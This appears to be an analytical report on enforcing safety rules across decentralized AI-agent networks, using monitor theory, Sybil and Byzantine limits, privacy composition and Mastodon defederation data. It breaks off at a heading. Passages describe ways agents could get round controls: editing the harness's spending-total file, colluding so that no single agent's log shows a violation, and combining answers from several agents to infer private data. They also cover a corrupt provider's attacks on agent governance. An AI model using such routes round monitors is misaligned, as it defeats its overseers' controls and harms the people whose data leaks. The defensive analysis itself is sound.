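# Enforcing safety on decentralized networks of AI services

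## What these networks are, and what it means to enforce a safety property

A decentralized network of AI services is a set of AI agents and software tools that have different owners and that find, call and pay one another over shared protocols. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps for someone, called its principal. No single party controls the network, so it isn't obvious who could enforce a safety rule. The operators of email servers, file-sharing networks and blockchains have faced the same problem for years, and their experience is the main evidence on what might work for agents.

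Suppose a furniture workshop gives its purchasing agent a budget of 5,000 euros and tells it to restock brass hinges. The agent searches a public registry, which is a directory of agents, and finds a seller the workshop has never dealt with. It reads the seller's description, asks the seller's agent for a price, calls a freight company's tool to calculate shipping, and pays. At least six parties control some part of this process. The workshop sets the budget and picks the software. A developer trained the language model. The registry's operator decides which sellers appear in a search. The seller runs the agent that quotes the price and can rewrite it overnight. The freight company controls what its tool returns, and a payment company decides whether the payment goes through. None of the six sees every step or can give orders to the other five.

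Most of the technology for this purchase exists. Google Cloud and PayPal are building a payment layer for shopping agents and merchant agents, according to *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), an announcement from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that looks after the main agent protocols.

### Agents, tools and the protocols between them

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describe an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, acts through the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. The model itself only produces text. A harness, the software around the model, turns that text into actions, feeds back the results and can stop for a human's approval before a risky step. (Reid and colleagues call the part that supplies tools and memory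 the scaffold, but many engineers call the whole wrapper a harness.)

Rules can be built into either the harness or the model. A spending cap in the harness is ordinary code. A tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the model's trained parameters. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter those parameters, the agent's owner can train the tendency away.

Agents commonly reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which a server offers a tool or a source of data, such as the freight company's price calculator, and a host is the application in which the agent runs. The host opens a separate client for each server, so the freight company's server cannot read the whole conversation or look into the other servers. The host also grants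 permissions, enforces security policy and handles the user's consent. All of this depends on whoever runs the host. The freight company receives a well-formed request but cannot see whether the application that sent it asked anyone's permission.

A listing in the official MCP Registry guarantees fairly little. Publishers supply the information about their own servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). They must prove that they own the name they publish under, for instance through a GitHub account or a web domain, but the MCP project leaves security scanning of the server's code to others. Under Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and broken servers, but they keep servers with security vulnerabilities and tell users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". A removed entry normally stays readable with the status "deleted", and the operators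 of other directories decide whether to drop it.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers connections between agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces it to four objects: agent cards, messages, tasks and artifacts. The seller's agent publishes an agent card, a machine-readable file at a fixed place on its web domain that lists the agent's identity, capabilities, address and authentication requirements. The workshop's agent reads the card and sends a message. The seller's agent then opens a task, which has an identifier and a state such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "rejected". The task's output, here a quotation, is an artifact.

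The workshop learns nothing else, so it does not see the seller's model, tools, memory or plan. Ghumare traces much of the protocol's complexity to this assumption that one agent cannot see inside another. Version 1.0, from March 2026, added signed cards, which let a reader check who issued a card but not whether its description is true.

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has overseen MCP since December 2025 and A2A since August 2026. Its backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), and in October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 member organisations. Its executive director, Mazin Gilbert, said that new members were asking "how agents authenticate, how their actions are verified" and who is accountable for an agent's conduct. The foundation maintains the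 text of the standards, but it does not run the agents that use them and cannot disconnect one.

Companies are still competing over discovery, the step at which the workshop's agent finds a seller. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists several overlapping schemes, including Agentic Resource Discovery, whose authors come from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. Branscombe argues that there are so many because control over how agents find services also brings influence over which services they find.

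The tools on these networks are heavily used. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's developer kits in the thirty days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. Downloads overstate use, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but other measures also rose sharply. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, according to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), in a count updated on 15 November 2026, found 64,935 servers in the official registry, up from about 2,000 a year earlier.

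There is much less evidence of strangers' agents dealing with one another. More than 150 organisations back A2A, and the Agentic AI Foundation reports production use in supply chains, finance and mobile phones. The foundation's most detailed example is Huawei's phone assistant, which hands tasks to agents inside apps, but Huawei and the app makers know each other. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, found that organisations rarely set out to make agents coordinate. Public-facing agents mostly did narrow jobs such as reading submitted documents. Consumers are less cautious, and some already send personal agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program, to deal with companies' customer services. The hinge purchase is therefore a little ahead of ordinary practice.

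### Network types and governance tiers

In a federated network, independently run servers exchange data through a common protocol, and each user relies on one server. Email and the social network Mastodon work this way. In a peer-to-peer network, participants serve one another directly. For example, users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol, send each other pieces of a file, so no central server has to hold it. Either kind of network can be permissionless, meaning that anyone who follows the protocol may join without asking for approval. That openness lets one party pose as many independent participants, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack.

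Agent networks mix these forms. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes the protocol as a layer for "peer-to-peer collaboration", and agents do send messages directly to each other. But a network that uses the protocol can still depend on three companies, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all built A2A into their clouds and can shut down agents that run on their servers.

The shape of a network also leaves open which rules bind two agents that meet on it. Reid and colleagues classify deployments on that basis, by the minimum of common governance between any two agents in an interaction, and arrive at three tiers:

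- **Singular governance.** One organisation deploys every agent, as an insurer might in an internal claims pipeline, and can change or stop any of them. It trusts the agents because it knows where they came from.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations put their agents into a shared setting, such as a marketplace, and accept its rules. Each governs its own agents and has no direct reach over the rest.
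- **Open environments.** No central body governs. Agents' owners start from distrust, and any common floor comes from standards that they adopt voluntarily. Reid and colleagues describe this as polycentric governance: rule-making by several independent authorities within one domain.

Federated governance differs from a federated network. Email is a federated network, but two providers can exchange mail without signing a common agreement, so much of email belongs in the open tier.

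A single transaction can also span more than one tier. The workshop and the seller have no agreement with each other, but both have accepted the payment company's terms, so they share rules for the payment but not for the haggling. Organisations may not notice which tier they are in. Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions, but they also warn about systems built for human customers. As soon as a customer sends an agent instead, the organisation is dealing with an agent it does not govern.

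### Safety properties

In computer science, a safety property is a rule that some stated bad thing never happens, such as "the agent never spends more than 5,000 euros". This sense is narrower than in "AI safety" because it concerns only the form of the rule, not how much harm a violation does. Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) introduced the term for programs in which several processes run at once. In Lamport's wording, a safety property "states that something will not happen", such as a program finishing with a wrong answer. A liveness property states that something must eventually happen, such as "the seller eventually ships the hinges".

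Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the distinction exact in 1985. Write an execution of a system as an infinite sequence of states, σ = s₀, s₁, s₂, …, where a system that halts simply repeats its last state. A property P is a set of executions, namely those that obey the rule. Then P is a safety property if the following holds:

> For every execution σ that is not in P, there is some n such that no execution beginning with s₀, s₁, …, sₙ is in P.

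So every violation appears within some finite stretch of behaviour, and nothing afterwards can undo it. If the agent spends 5,200 euros, a refund brings back the money, but the overspending stays in the history, so every continuation of that history breaks the rule.

Any finite sequence of states can be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property, so no finite record can prove a violation. Even if the hinges have not left the warehouse after a year, the seller might still ship them tomorrow. Buyers get round this by setting deadlines. "No order stays unshipped for more than 14 days" is a safety property, and if an order is still unshipped on the fifteenth day, the buyer has proof of a violation. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The workshop wants the right hinges, which means never receiving wrong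 ones (safety) and eventually receiving some (liveness).

The definition is hard to apply on open networks because it depends on the full sequence of the system's states, and nobody has a complete record of it. The workshop and the seller each have their own logs, and A2A gives neither a right to see the other's. A violation can therefore occur without the knowledge of anyone who could act on it.

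### Four strengths of enforcement

Enforcing a safety property means making violations impossible, or detecting them and penalizing them enough to make them rare. We can distinguish four strengths of enforcement.

Prevention makes the bad step unavailable. For example, the workshop's harness adds up the payments so far and blocks any new payment that would push the total over the limit.

Detection with exclusion means finding violations after they happen and shutting out the violators. For example, buyers who receive counterfeit hinges report the seller, and the registry's operator removes the listing. This works only if somebody checks for violations, the violator can't easily return under a new name, and other participants honour the ban.

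Deterrence leaves a bad action possible but makes it unprofitable on average. Suppose a seller cares only about money, gains g from cheating, and keeps that gain even if caught. If p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty, cheating stops paying once p × F is greater than g. If the seller gains 100 euros from a cheat that buyers catch one time in ten, the penalty must be above 1,000 euros. It may be a fine or a stake, which is money the seller deposits in advance and loses if caught. The penalty has to fall on an identifiable party rather than on the agent itself. Reid and colleagues want such a party to answer for each agent, and they note that agents' identities are transient and that dismissal and liability do not deter them.

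Containment limits the damage from violations that get through. If the workshop's agent pays from a prepaid account with 300 euros in it, a crooked seller can take at most that amount.

The strength of a control depends on the rule it enforces. A spending cap prevents overspending, but it only limits the loss to a fraudulent seller. Reid and colleagues make a simpler distinction between prevention controls, which act before a failure, and recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit its consequences. They add that both kinds depend on foundations such as identity, logging and shared records, which somebody first has to build on an open network.

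### Four test rules

From here on, this report uses four rules as test cases. Each is a safety property once someone has defined what counts as the bad event, and the rules differ in how hard that event is to recognise.

- **(a) Data arrives unaltered.** The bad event is that a recipient accepts something other than what the sender sent. A comparison of the two versions settles the question, and whoever makes it need not understand the contents.
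- **(b) An agent never spends above its limit.** If the agent's payments are p₁, p₂, p₃, … and its limit is L, the running total p₁ + … + pₜ must not exceed L after any payment t. Recognising a violation takes a full list of payments. That gets harder when the agent has several accounts, or starts further agents that spend on its behalf.
- **(c) No agent helps with a forbidden task.** Here somebody has to judge what a request is for. A scan of a website for security holes is maintenance when the site's owner orders it and may be preparation for a break-in when a stranger does, and the two requests can match word for word. In an open environment somebody also has to settle which tasks are forbidden.
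- **(d) No group of agents jointly does what none may do alone.** No agent may knock a website offline. A hundred thousand agents each send the site a few requests, all within the limit for a single visitor, and the site goes down. The bad event appears only in the joint record, and every agent's own log is clean. Reid and colleagues make the general point that such failures do not decompose across individual agents, so anyone who checks the agents one at a time will find nothing wrong.

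## What theory says can be enforced without a central authority

Several results in computer science and economics show limits on what independent parties can enforce on one another. Most predate AI agents, but they apply to programs and participants of any kind. Each result rests on assumptions, and network designers can sometimes avoid a limit by dropping an assumption.

### What a monitor can stop

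Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and spending caps in an agent's harness work this way. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

The proof rests on three limits of the monitor. It observes only one execution, so it must evaluate that execution without comparing it with others the program might have produced. It cannot observe future steps, and the program might stop at any point, so it cannot allow a bad beginning that later steps might repair. If it rejects an execution, it does so after a finite number of steps. Any rule enforceable within these limits is a safety property.

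In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor can forbid a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can do nothing. A monitor that can also hold an action back and release it later can enforce somewhat more. An escrow service holds back the payment in this way, keeping the buyer's money until the goods arrive.

Rule (b), the spending limit, suits a monitor well because the monitor only has to store the total spent so far and check it against the limit before each payment.

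Even so, monitors cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is the rule that nobody waits longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can detect a violation but cannot prevent it, because it cannot stop time from passing. In general, a monitor must see every relevant step, be able to prevent it, and be safe from tampering by the program. The workshop's spending cap can fail to meet any of these conditions. The agent may have a second payment account that the harness doesn't know about. A merchant who has stored the card number may charge it again next month. Or the agent may have permission to edit the file where the harness keeps the total.

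Rule (c), no help with forbidden tasks, can fail a different condition. Schneider requires that the monitor can compute its test from the current step and what it has stored, and that the test always gives an answer. In the website scan example, a monitor that can observe neither who owns the site nor what the requester intends must either allow both the lawful and the unlawful request or block both.

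Designers therefore enforce a substitute rule. For example, a harness can refuse every scan that lacks a permission signed by the site's owner. This rule is stricter than the original, so enforcing it enforces the original too, but it also blocks some harmless scans. Another common substitute uses a classifier, a model trained to flag dangerous requests. This is weaker because it enforces only the rule "no request that the classifier flags", so dangerous requests that the classifier misses go through.

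All of this assumes that whoever runs the monitor wants the rule kept. On an open network, the agent's owner runs the harness and can remove the monitor, so other members have to protect themselves by checking what they receive. They can do this for rule (a), which requires unaltered data, because the recipient's software decides what to accept and can use a digital signature to test whether the data matches what the sender signed. But the signature shows only that the holder of a certain key signed the data, not who that holder is or how many other keys they have.

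### Why a new name proves so little

Networks often make up for unreliable members by using several at once. A user might store a file with three hosts, or ask five agents to check one answer. This helps only if the hosts or agents belong to different parties. Douceur concluded in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, in practice, strangers on a network cannot prove they are different parties without a central authority to vouch for them.

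Douceur's model makes assumptions that favor the defenders. Every message reaches everyone within a bounded time, no one can block anyone else, and members can use cryptography. But members know each other only through messages, so two names can show that they belong to two parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. In a typical puzzle, the newcomer receives a random number y and must find two numbers x and z such that a scrambling function applied to x, y and z together yields a result ending in a set number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, while checking a solution takes one calculation.

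Four short proofs show how this goes wrong:

- The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member. If that member is a phone, a machine with a thousand times the phone's power can pass as a thousand members.
- If the tests take place at different times, one machine can take them one after another and collect names without limit.
- Suppose members admit anyone for whom q existing members vouch. An attacker who gets q names in can then admit any number of others.
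- Honest vouchers fail as well if they don't coordinate their tests. With 100 honest members and five vouchers per newcomer, a single phone can pass the tests of twenty separate groups of five, and end up with twenty names.

To rule out false identities, all members would need nearly equal resources and would have to test all newcomers at the same time across the whole network. Douceur considered this unrealistic for any large system. He did not prove this, but it is hard to dispute for a network that has to admit both phones and data centres.

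Some networks rely on an implicit central authority. Douceur pointed out that a system that identifies members by their internet addresses depends on the bodies that assign those addresses. The official MCP registry similarly relies on domain names and GitHub accounts, but two names can have the same owner, since anyone can buy a second domain. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that Douceur gave no method for an authority to check that each party gets only one identity, and that in practice this takes a manual or in-person process. *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (2016) documents real cases of relays under common control in Tor, an anonymity network run by volunteers. Some of these groups of relays hijacked Bitcoin transactions.

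Easily replaced names also weaken punishment, because an expelled member can come back as a stranger. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) analyzes the resulting harm with a model in which players are paired at random each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and as many newcomers arrive. Everyone can look up the full history of every name.

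In a repeated game where players cannot change their names, nearly everyone cooperates, because the others punish a cheat in the next round. But if players can change names at will, one can cheat, gain a point and return as a newcomer. The only remedy is to disadvantage newcomers. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, established players cheat newcomers just often enough that a player loses as much by starting again as it gained by cheating. The average score then falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each round. The average is about 0.95 if a tenth leave and about 0.86 if a quarter leave.

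These dues also fall on newcomers who intend to behave well. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than this one. For example, if players trusted all newcomers until somebody cheated and then stopped cooperating altogether, cooperation would quickly collapse, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

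The model's loss of only 5% rests on favorable assumptions. Its players share a complete and accurate public history, which open agent networks lack, and cheating never gains more than one point. If a new seller's agent can steal 5,000 euros from one sale, its dues would have to be worth about that much before anyone could safely trust it with such an order.

### How many liars a vote can survive

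Members might instead decide by vote, for instance on whether to expel a seller. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it may do anything at all, including telling half the network one thing and the other half the opposite. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport showed that the honest members can be sure of reaching the same decision despite f Byzantine ones only if the total membership n is at least 3f + 1.

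The reason is easiest to see where messages can arrive late, as they do on the internet. Members cannot wait for more than n − f votes, because the f dishonest members may never send theirs. Any two groups of n − f voters share at least n − 2f members. If all the shared members were dishonest, they could vote both ways, and one group might decide to expel the seller while the other decided to keep it. Preventing this requires at least one honest member in the overlap, so n − 2f must be larger than f, which means n must be larger than 3f.

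Suppose a network has 100 honest members and 49 false identities, so that a decision takes 149 − 49 = 100 votes. The honest members split evenly over whether to expel a seller, and the false identities tell each half that they agree with it. Each half counts 99 votes, one too few, so neither acts and they can try again. With a fiftieth false identity, the threshold is still 150 − 50 = 100, but each half now counts 100 votes. Half the honest members expel the seller while the other half keep trading with it. Requiring 101 votes wouldn't help, because the 50 false identities could then block every decision by not voting.

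The bound on dishonest members is higher if messages are signed and always arrive within a known time, because honest members can then compare the votes they received and catch a member who voted both ways. Few open networks can guarantee delivery within a known time.

Even when the bound holds, it guarantees only that honest members agree, and they may agree on something false. If none of them can tell a lawful scan from an unlawful one, a vote will not settle rule (c). The number f includes every member that misbehaves for any reason. If 60 of the 149 members run the same language model and one trick fools it, the network has 60 faults at once.

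The bound also counts members, and where names are free, an attacker can easily create the fifty. Blockchains avoid this problem by not counting names. Under proof of work, Bitcoin's method, participants race to solve puzzles, and the chance of adding the next batch of transactions depends on a participant's share of the total computing power, so spreading one machine over a thousand names gains nothing. Because the race never ends, an attacker also can't use the same machine for one name after another, which is the attack in Douceur's second proof.

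Under proof of stake, votes count in proportion to deposits. If 100 honest members deposit 1,000 euros each, an attacker needs 50,000 euros to reach the dangerous third of the total, whether it uses one identity or fifty. If control of the network is worth more than that, someone may well pay. Putting a price on influence doesn't prove that any two participants are different, and it doesn't prevent concentration. A handful of mining pools hold most of Bitcoin's computing power, and a few staking services hold a large part of Ethereum's deposits.

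### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

Two of Schneider's monitors running on the same program together enforce both rules. However, giving every agent in a network a good monitor does not guarantee that the network is safe, because the agents could still break rule (d), which forbids them to do jointly what none may do alone.

*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives an example of two hospitals that publish anonymised records, and the example applies directly to agents. Suppose each hospital has an agent that answers questions about its patients, and a privacy filter blocks any answer that fits fewer than four people. Alice is 28, lives in postal district 13012 and has recently visited both hospitals. Her employer knows this and asks each agent which conditions it has recorded for patients of about her age and district.

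The first agent finds four matching patients: one with AIDS, one with heart disease and two with a viral infection. The second finds six, whose conditions include AIDS, flu, tuberculosis and cancer. Both answers pass the filter. Only AIDS is on both lists, so the employer now knows Alice's diagnosis. Ganta and colleagues ran the same attack on two census databases and confirmed that several standard anonymisation methods are vulnerable to it.

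A stricter filter on each agent would not solve the general problem. Suppose Alice's test result is a bit h, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. One agent publishes a random bit r, chosen by a fair coin toss. The other publishes r if h is 0 and the opposite of r if h is 1. Neither published bit alone contains any information about Alice, but anyone who sees both can learn her result by checking whether they match.

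The joint record would expose both that trick and the flood of requests that takes a website down. A monitor placed where it can observe all the activity would be enough in these cases. The website's own server receives every request and could cap the total, but it would then turn away honest visitors, which is partly what the attacker wanted.

Some secrecy rules are harder to enforce because even a complete record of what happened does not show whether anyone broke them. For example, if a stranger asks the hospital's agent about Alice, it might reply "please telephone the clinic". That reply reveals nothing if the agent gives it about everybody, but it reveals her diagnosis if the agent gives it only about patients with HIV. To tell the two cases apart, you have to know what the agent would have replied if Alice did not have HIV.

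In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed a theory of such rules. An ordinary property is a set of permitted executions, so each execution can be checked alone. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, where a system is the set of all executions it can produce. In Alice's case, two executions that differ only in her diagnosis but lead to different replies prove a violation. They call a rule k-safety if k executions are always enough to prove a violation, so this one is 2-safety. They proved that a system obeys a k-safety rule exactly when k copies of it, run side by side, obey a certain ordinary safety property.

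Anyone who has the program can use this method in practice. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, extended it to a larger class of hyperproperties, including all those they had seen that express security conditions. A stranger on an agent network doesn't have the program, since A2A deliberately hides an agent's model and memory. Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so two different replies to the same question prove little unless the question is repeated many times.

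Systems that each keep their data secret can leak it when connected. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) shows when this happens for a family of secrecy rules. One rule, generalized noninterference, requires that whatever an outsider sees is compatible with any secret input. It still holds when one system's output feeds into another, but generally not when the second system also sends output back, as happens when two agents negotiate a price. The paper shows that a stronger rule, separability, holds even with feedback. However, separability requires that outsiders' actions cannot affect the secret side at all, which rules out an agent that opens a patient's file in response to a stranger's question.

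*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested whether an attacking agent could infer sensitive information by combining answers from several language-model agents. Each defending agent held one harmless table, such as customers' names, purchases or insurance claims. In one case, the attacker could work out that a customer called John, who had no diagnosis, was checking himself for heart trouble. The test used 119 scenarios, some sensitive and some innocent. When each agent reasoned alone, two of the three models blocked only 31% to 39% of the sensitive questions. Agents that tried to guess the questioner's purpose blocked 89% to 97%, but the success rate on innocent tasks fell to between 53% and 62%.

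Patil and colleagues' agents struck the best balance when they pooled their records of questions and answers and any one of them could veto a reply. They blocked 86% to 90% of the sensitive questions and completed 66% to 70% of the innocent tasks. The attacker started with a correct plan, so these results are close to a worst case for the defenders, but the defenders also had the advantage of knowing that they faced a single questioner. On an open network, the attacker could question each agent under a different name, and pooling records would require rival companies to show one another who had asked them what. The veto would also let one malicious member block every reply.

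### What the results leave open

One solution is to bring back a central authority, but only for admission. Friedman and Resnick designed a version that preserves anonymity. An intermediary checks a person's real identity and then signs one pseudonym for each community, using a cryptographic method that hides the pseudonym from the intermediary. The person can't get a second one for the same community, so they can't escape a bad reputation by changing pseudonyms. Everyone still has to trust the intermediary not to issue extra pseudonyms.

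In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) examined what happens when a trusted central provider is corrupt. They studied SAGA, a system in which the provider ties every agent to a user with a verified identity and decides which agents may contact each other. Acting as a corrupt provider, they carried out 16 attacks. In one, the provider skipped the identity check, so agents could join with no human answerable for them. In others, it ignored an owner's order to revoke an agent, or put agents in touch against their owners' wishes.

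Their strongest defence replaces the single provider with several copies that vote. By the bound above, it needs four copies to tolerate one corrupt copy, and ten to tolerate three. On the most common type of request, this version handled roughly 1% of the original's traffic. The added delay was less severe, since setting up a contact took about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.3 in tasks where the language models needed 8 to 34 seconds. Laws and colleagues suggest reserving the voting version for the most sensitive agents. Voting does not protect confidentiality, because a single corrupt copy can still leak users' data. The four copies also need to be actually independent, which they are not if one employee of a cloud company can access them all.

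Networks can also charge for entry, either as a fee or as a bond that members lose if they misbehave. Only a bond requires someone to judge misbehaviour, but Friedman and Resnick found that fees work badly when members differ in wealth. If a euro matters a hundredth as much to rich members as to poor ones, a fee high enough to deter the rich from misbehaving will keep the poor out.

Local limits work without a judge or a vote. If the workshop gives its three purchasing agents 2,000, 2,000 and 1,000 euros, their total spending stays within 5,000 even if they never communicate. This loses some flexibility, since the third agent can't place an order for 1,200 euros even if the others have money left. An agent that starts further agents has to share its own allowance with them. This works because the workshop knows all its agents and hands out the money. It doesn't work when a hundred thousand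 strangers' agents each send a website a few requests, because nobody sets allowances for them.

Privacy has a similar local limit. Under differential privacy, a data holder adds random noise to its answers so that one person's record can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Ganta and colleagues showed that this protection, unlike the four-patient filter, still holds when others publish data about the same people. But it weakens with each additional answer because the values of ε add up. If a hundred agents each answer with ε = 0.1, the combined factor can reach e^10, or about 22,000. The noise also makes the method better suited to statistics than to questions about one patient's appointment.

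The remaining option is to accept that violations will happen and catch enough of them. In a less demanding defence from Laws and colleagues, ordinary users test the provider with requests whose correct outcome they know, such as trying to contact an agent they have just revoked. If users make m checks every δ seconds, the provider cheats on a fraction a of requests, and each check detects cheating with probability q, the expected time to catch the provider is δ / (1 − (1 − aq)^m). With four perfect checks (q = 1) every 15 seconds, this is about 20 seconds if the provider cheats on 30% of requests and about an hour if it cheats on one in a thousand.

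The formula assumes that the provider treats the testers like everyone else. A provider that wants to cut off one particular customer can serve all the others honestly, testers included, and only the victim's own checks would reveal it. Laws and colleagues also built a monitor that compares all of the provider's traffic with its database. The monitor caught every attack in their tests and kept about 95% of the original speed. But the cloud operator runs it, so users have to trust the operator instead.

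## How Mastodon servers and email providers refuse to connect

A server's operator can stop connecting to another server without a vote or a trusted provider. Mastodon has several thousand servers, and their administrators call this defederation. It is their main sanction against servers whose users spam or harass people. Email providers have refused mail from spammers since the 1990s.

Mastodon belongs to the Fediverse, a group of social networks that exchange posts through a protocol called ActivityPub. When a user follows someone on another server, the user's own server subscribes to that account, receives each new post and stores a copy.

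### What happens when one server blocks another

Suppose users of a server called Rowdy keep harassing people on a server for birdwatchers. The birdwatchers' administrator has no authority over Rowdy and can act only on what arrives from it. Mastodon's documentation describes three settings for doing so, each of which applies to a whole server.

The mildest setting rejects media, so Rowdy's posts arrive without pictures, avatars or other files. The next setting, "limit", hides Rowdy's users from every birdwatcher who doesn't already follow them. Their posts still arrive, and birdwatchers can still find them by searching. But they can follow a birdwatcher only with that birdwatcher's approval, and the birdwatchers' server filters notifications about them by default.

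The third setting, "suspend", cuts the connection. The birdwatchers' server refuses messages from Rowdy and stores nothing from it except usernames. It also deletes all follows between the two servers, in both directions, and lifting the suspension later doesn't restore them.

Rowdy still has its own copies of the birdwatchers' earlier posts, and the birdwatchers' administrator cannot delete them. By default, Rowdy's users can also keep reading the birdwatchers' public posts. An administrator can make this harder with a setting that requires other servers to identify themselves before they fetch a post, but many public posts are also web pages that anyone can open.

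The block changes nothing on other servers. Suppose a gardeners' server exchanges posts with both sides, and a Rowdy user writes an abusive reply to a birdwatcher. A gardener who follows both people sees the post and the abusive reply, but the birdwatcher doesn't see the reply and so may not know there is anything to answer.

A block also applies only to a domain name. According to Fedi.Tips' *How to block (defederate) a server on Mastodon*, blocking a domain covers all its subdomains, but Rowdy's owner can buy another domain and start again as an unknown server. An individual troll can return even more easily by opening an account on a server that the birdwatchers still trust. Administrators can keep out unknown servers by exchanging posts only with servers on an approved list. This is an extreme version of the dues that newcomers face in Friedman and Resnick's model, and it gives up most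 of the openness that draws people to the network.

### Gab

The largest test of defederation came from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right. On 4 July 2019, Gab replaced its own software with a modified copy of Mastodon, which is open source. Apple and Google had kept Gab's app out of their stores, and the change let its users connect through apps made for Mastodon. Gab became the largest Mastodon server of its time, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Common Abuses on Mastodon*.

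Mastodon's developers condemned Gab but could not remove it. Most servers blocked Gab's domains, and two popular apps, Tusky and Toot!, blocked it as well. The Stanford Internet Observatory points out that nobody coordinated this response and that it protected only users whose administrators chose to act.

Some months later, Gab itself switched off federation. Its chief technology officer said most of its users weren't using the feature. The blocks may have left them few people to talk to, or they may never have wanted to talk to Mastodon's users. Gab claimed more than 1.1 million registered accounts in April 2020, and it is still running in 2026.

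Gab's suppliers had done it more damage a year earlier. In October 2018, a Gab user murdered eleven people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. Gab's hosting company, its domain registrar and several payment firms then dropped it, and it was offline for about a week until another registrar accepted it. Those companies could take Gab down because it ran on their services, while other Mastodon servers only exchanged posts with it and so could only cut it off from their own users.

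### What blocking does to the people behind the block

Gab is a single, extreme case. For ordinary blocks, the best evidence comes from Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*. They checked servers' published blocklists every day to find when each block began, and selected 214 blocks between servers whose users had been replying to one another. They compared 258 affected accounts on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers with similar unaffected accounts, over the 13 weeks before and after each block.

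A typical account on a blocked server went from 24.9 posts a week just before the block to 19.6 just after it, while its matched counterpart wrote 22.8. Accounts on the blocking servers lost no more activity than their counterparts. Google's Perspective model scored the tone of the posts by estimating how likely people are to find a comment rude enough to leave the discussion, and the scores didn't measurably change on either side.

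So a server loses little by blocking another, which helps explain why administrators block so freely. But blocks are a poor deterrent, because Mastodon doesn't show users of a blocked server that the block exists or who provoked it, and the person responsible may never connect their smaller audience with their own conduct. Colglazier and colleagues also excluded accounts affected by blocks on more than one day, so their figures describe a single block, not a boycott like the one against Gab.

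When one server rejects another, most of the people who lose an audience have probably done nothing wrong. Hassan, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web*, studied 1,298 servers that run Pleroma, a program that can exchange posts with Mastodon. The servers rejected by at least one other made up only 15.5% of the total but held 86.2% of the users. The researchers could score the posts of some users on the rejected servers, and 95.8% of those users did not count as harmful.

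That last figure probably overstates the share of harmless users. A user counted as harmful only if their posts averaged at least 0.8 out of 1 for toxicity, profanity or sexual content, and someone who mixes vicious abuse with small talk can easily average half that. With a threshold of 0.5, the harmless share falls to 86.4%. About one post in twelve on these servers was harmful. Hassan and colleagues also examined the rejected servers and, of those they could label, classed nine in ten as toxic, profane or sexually explicit. The administrators mostly blocked servers with a real problem, but they also cut off many users who had not caused it.

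Over a longer period, the pattern of blocks is steady. *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* (Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,413 servers from August 2023 to July 2024. About 932 of them blocked others, and 4,848 were blocked. From one day to the next, 98.6% of pairs of servers kept the same relationship, even though the set of blocking servers kept changing. In simulations, news spread easily from the blocking servers to the rest but often died out going the other way.

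Arregui-García and colleagues conclude that decentralized moderation effectively isolates "norm-violating domains without centralized control". Their data support the network's stability better than the isolation of those domains. Of the 5,413 servers in the sample, 4,848 had a block against them, so nine in ten were "norm-violating" by at least one server's judgment, and most of them were clearly still connected to much of the network. The researchers used a single snapshot of who follows whom, which makes some of the stability automatic. They also assumed in their simulation that news needs more reinforcement to cross between the two groups than to spread within one.

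### Shared blocklists

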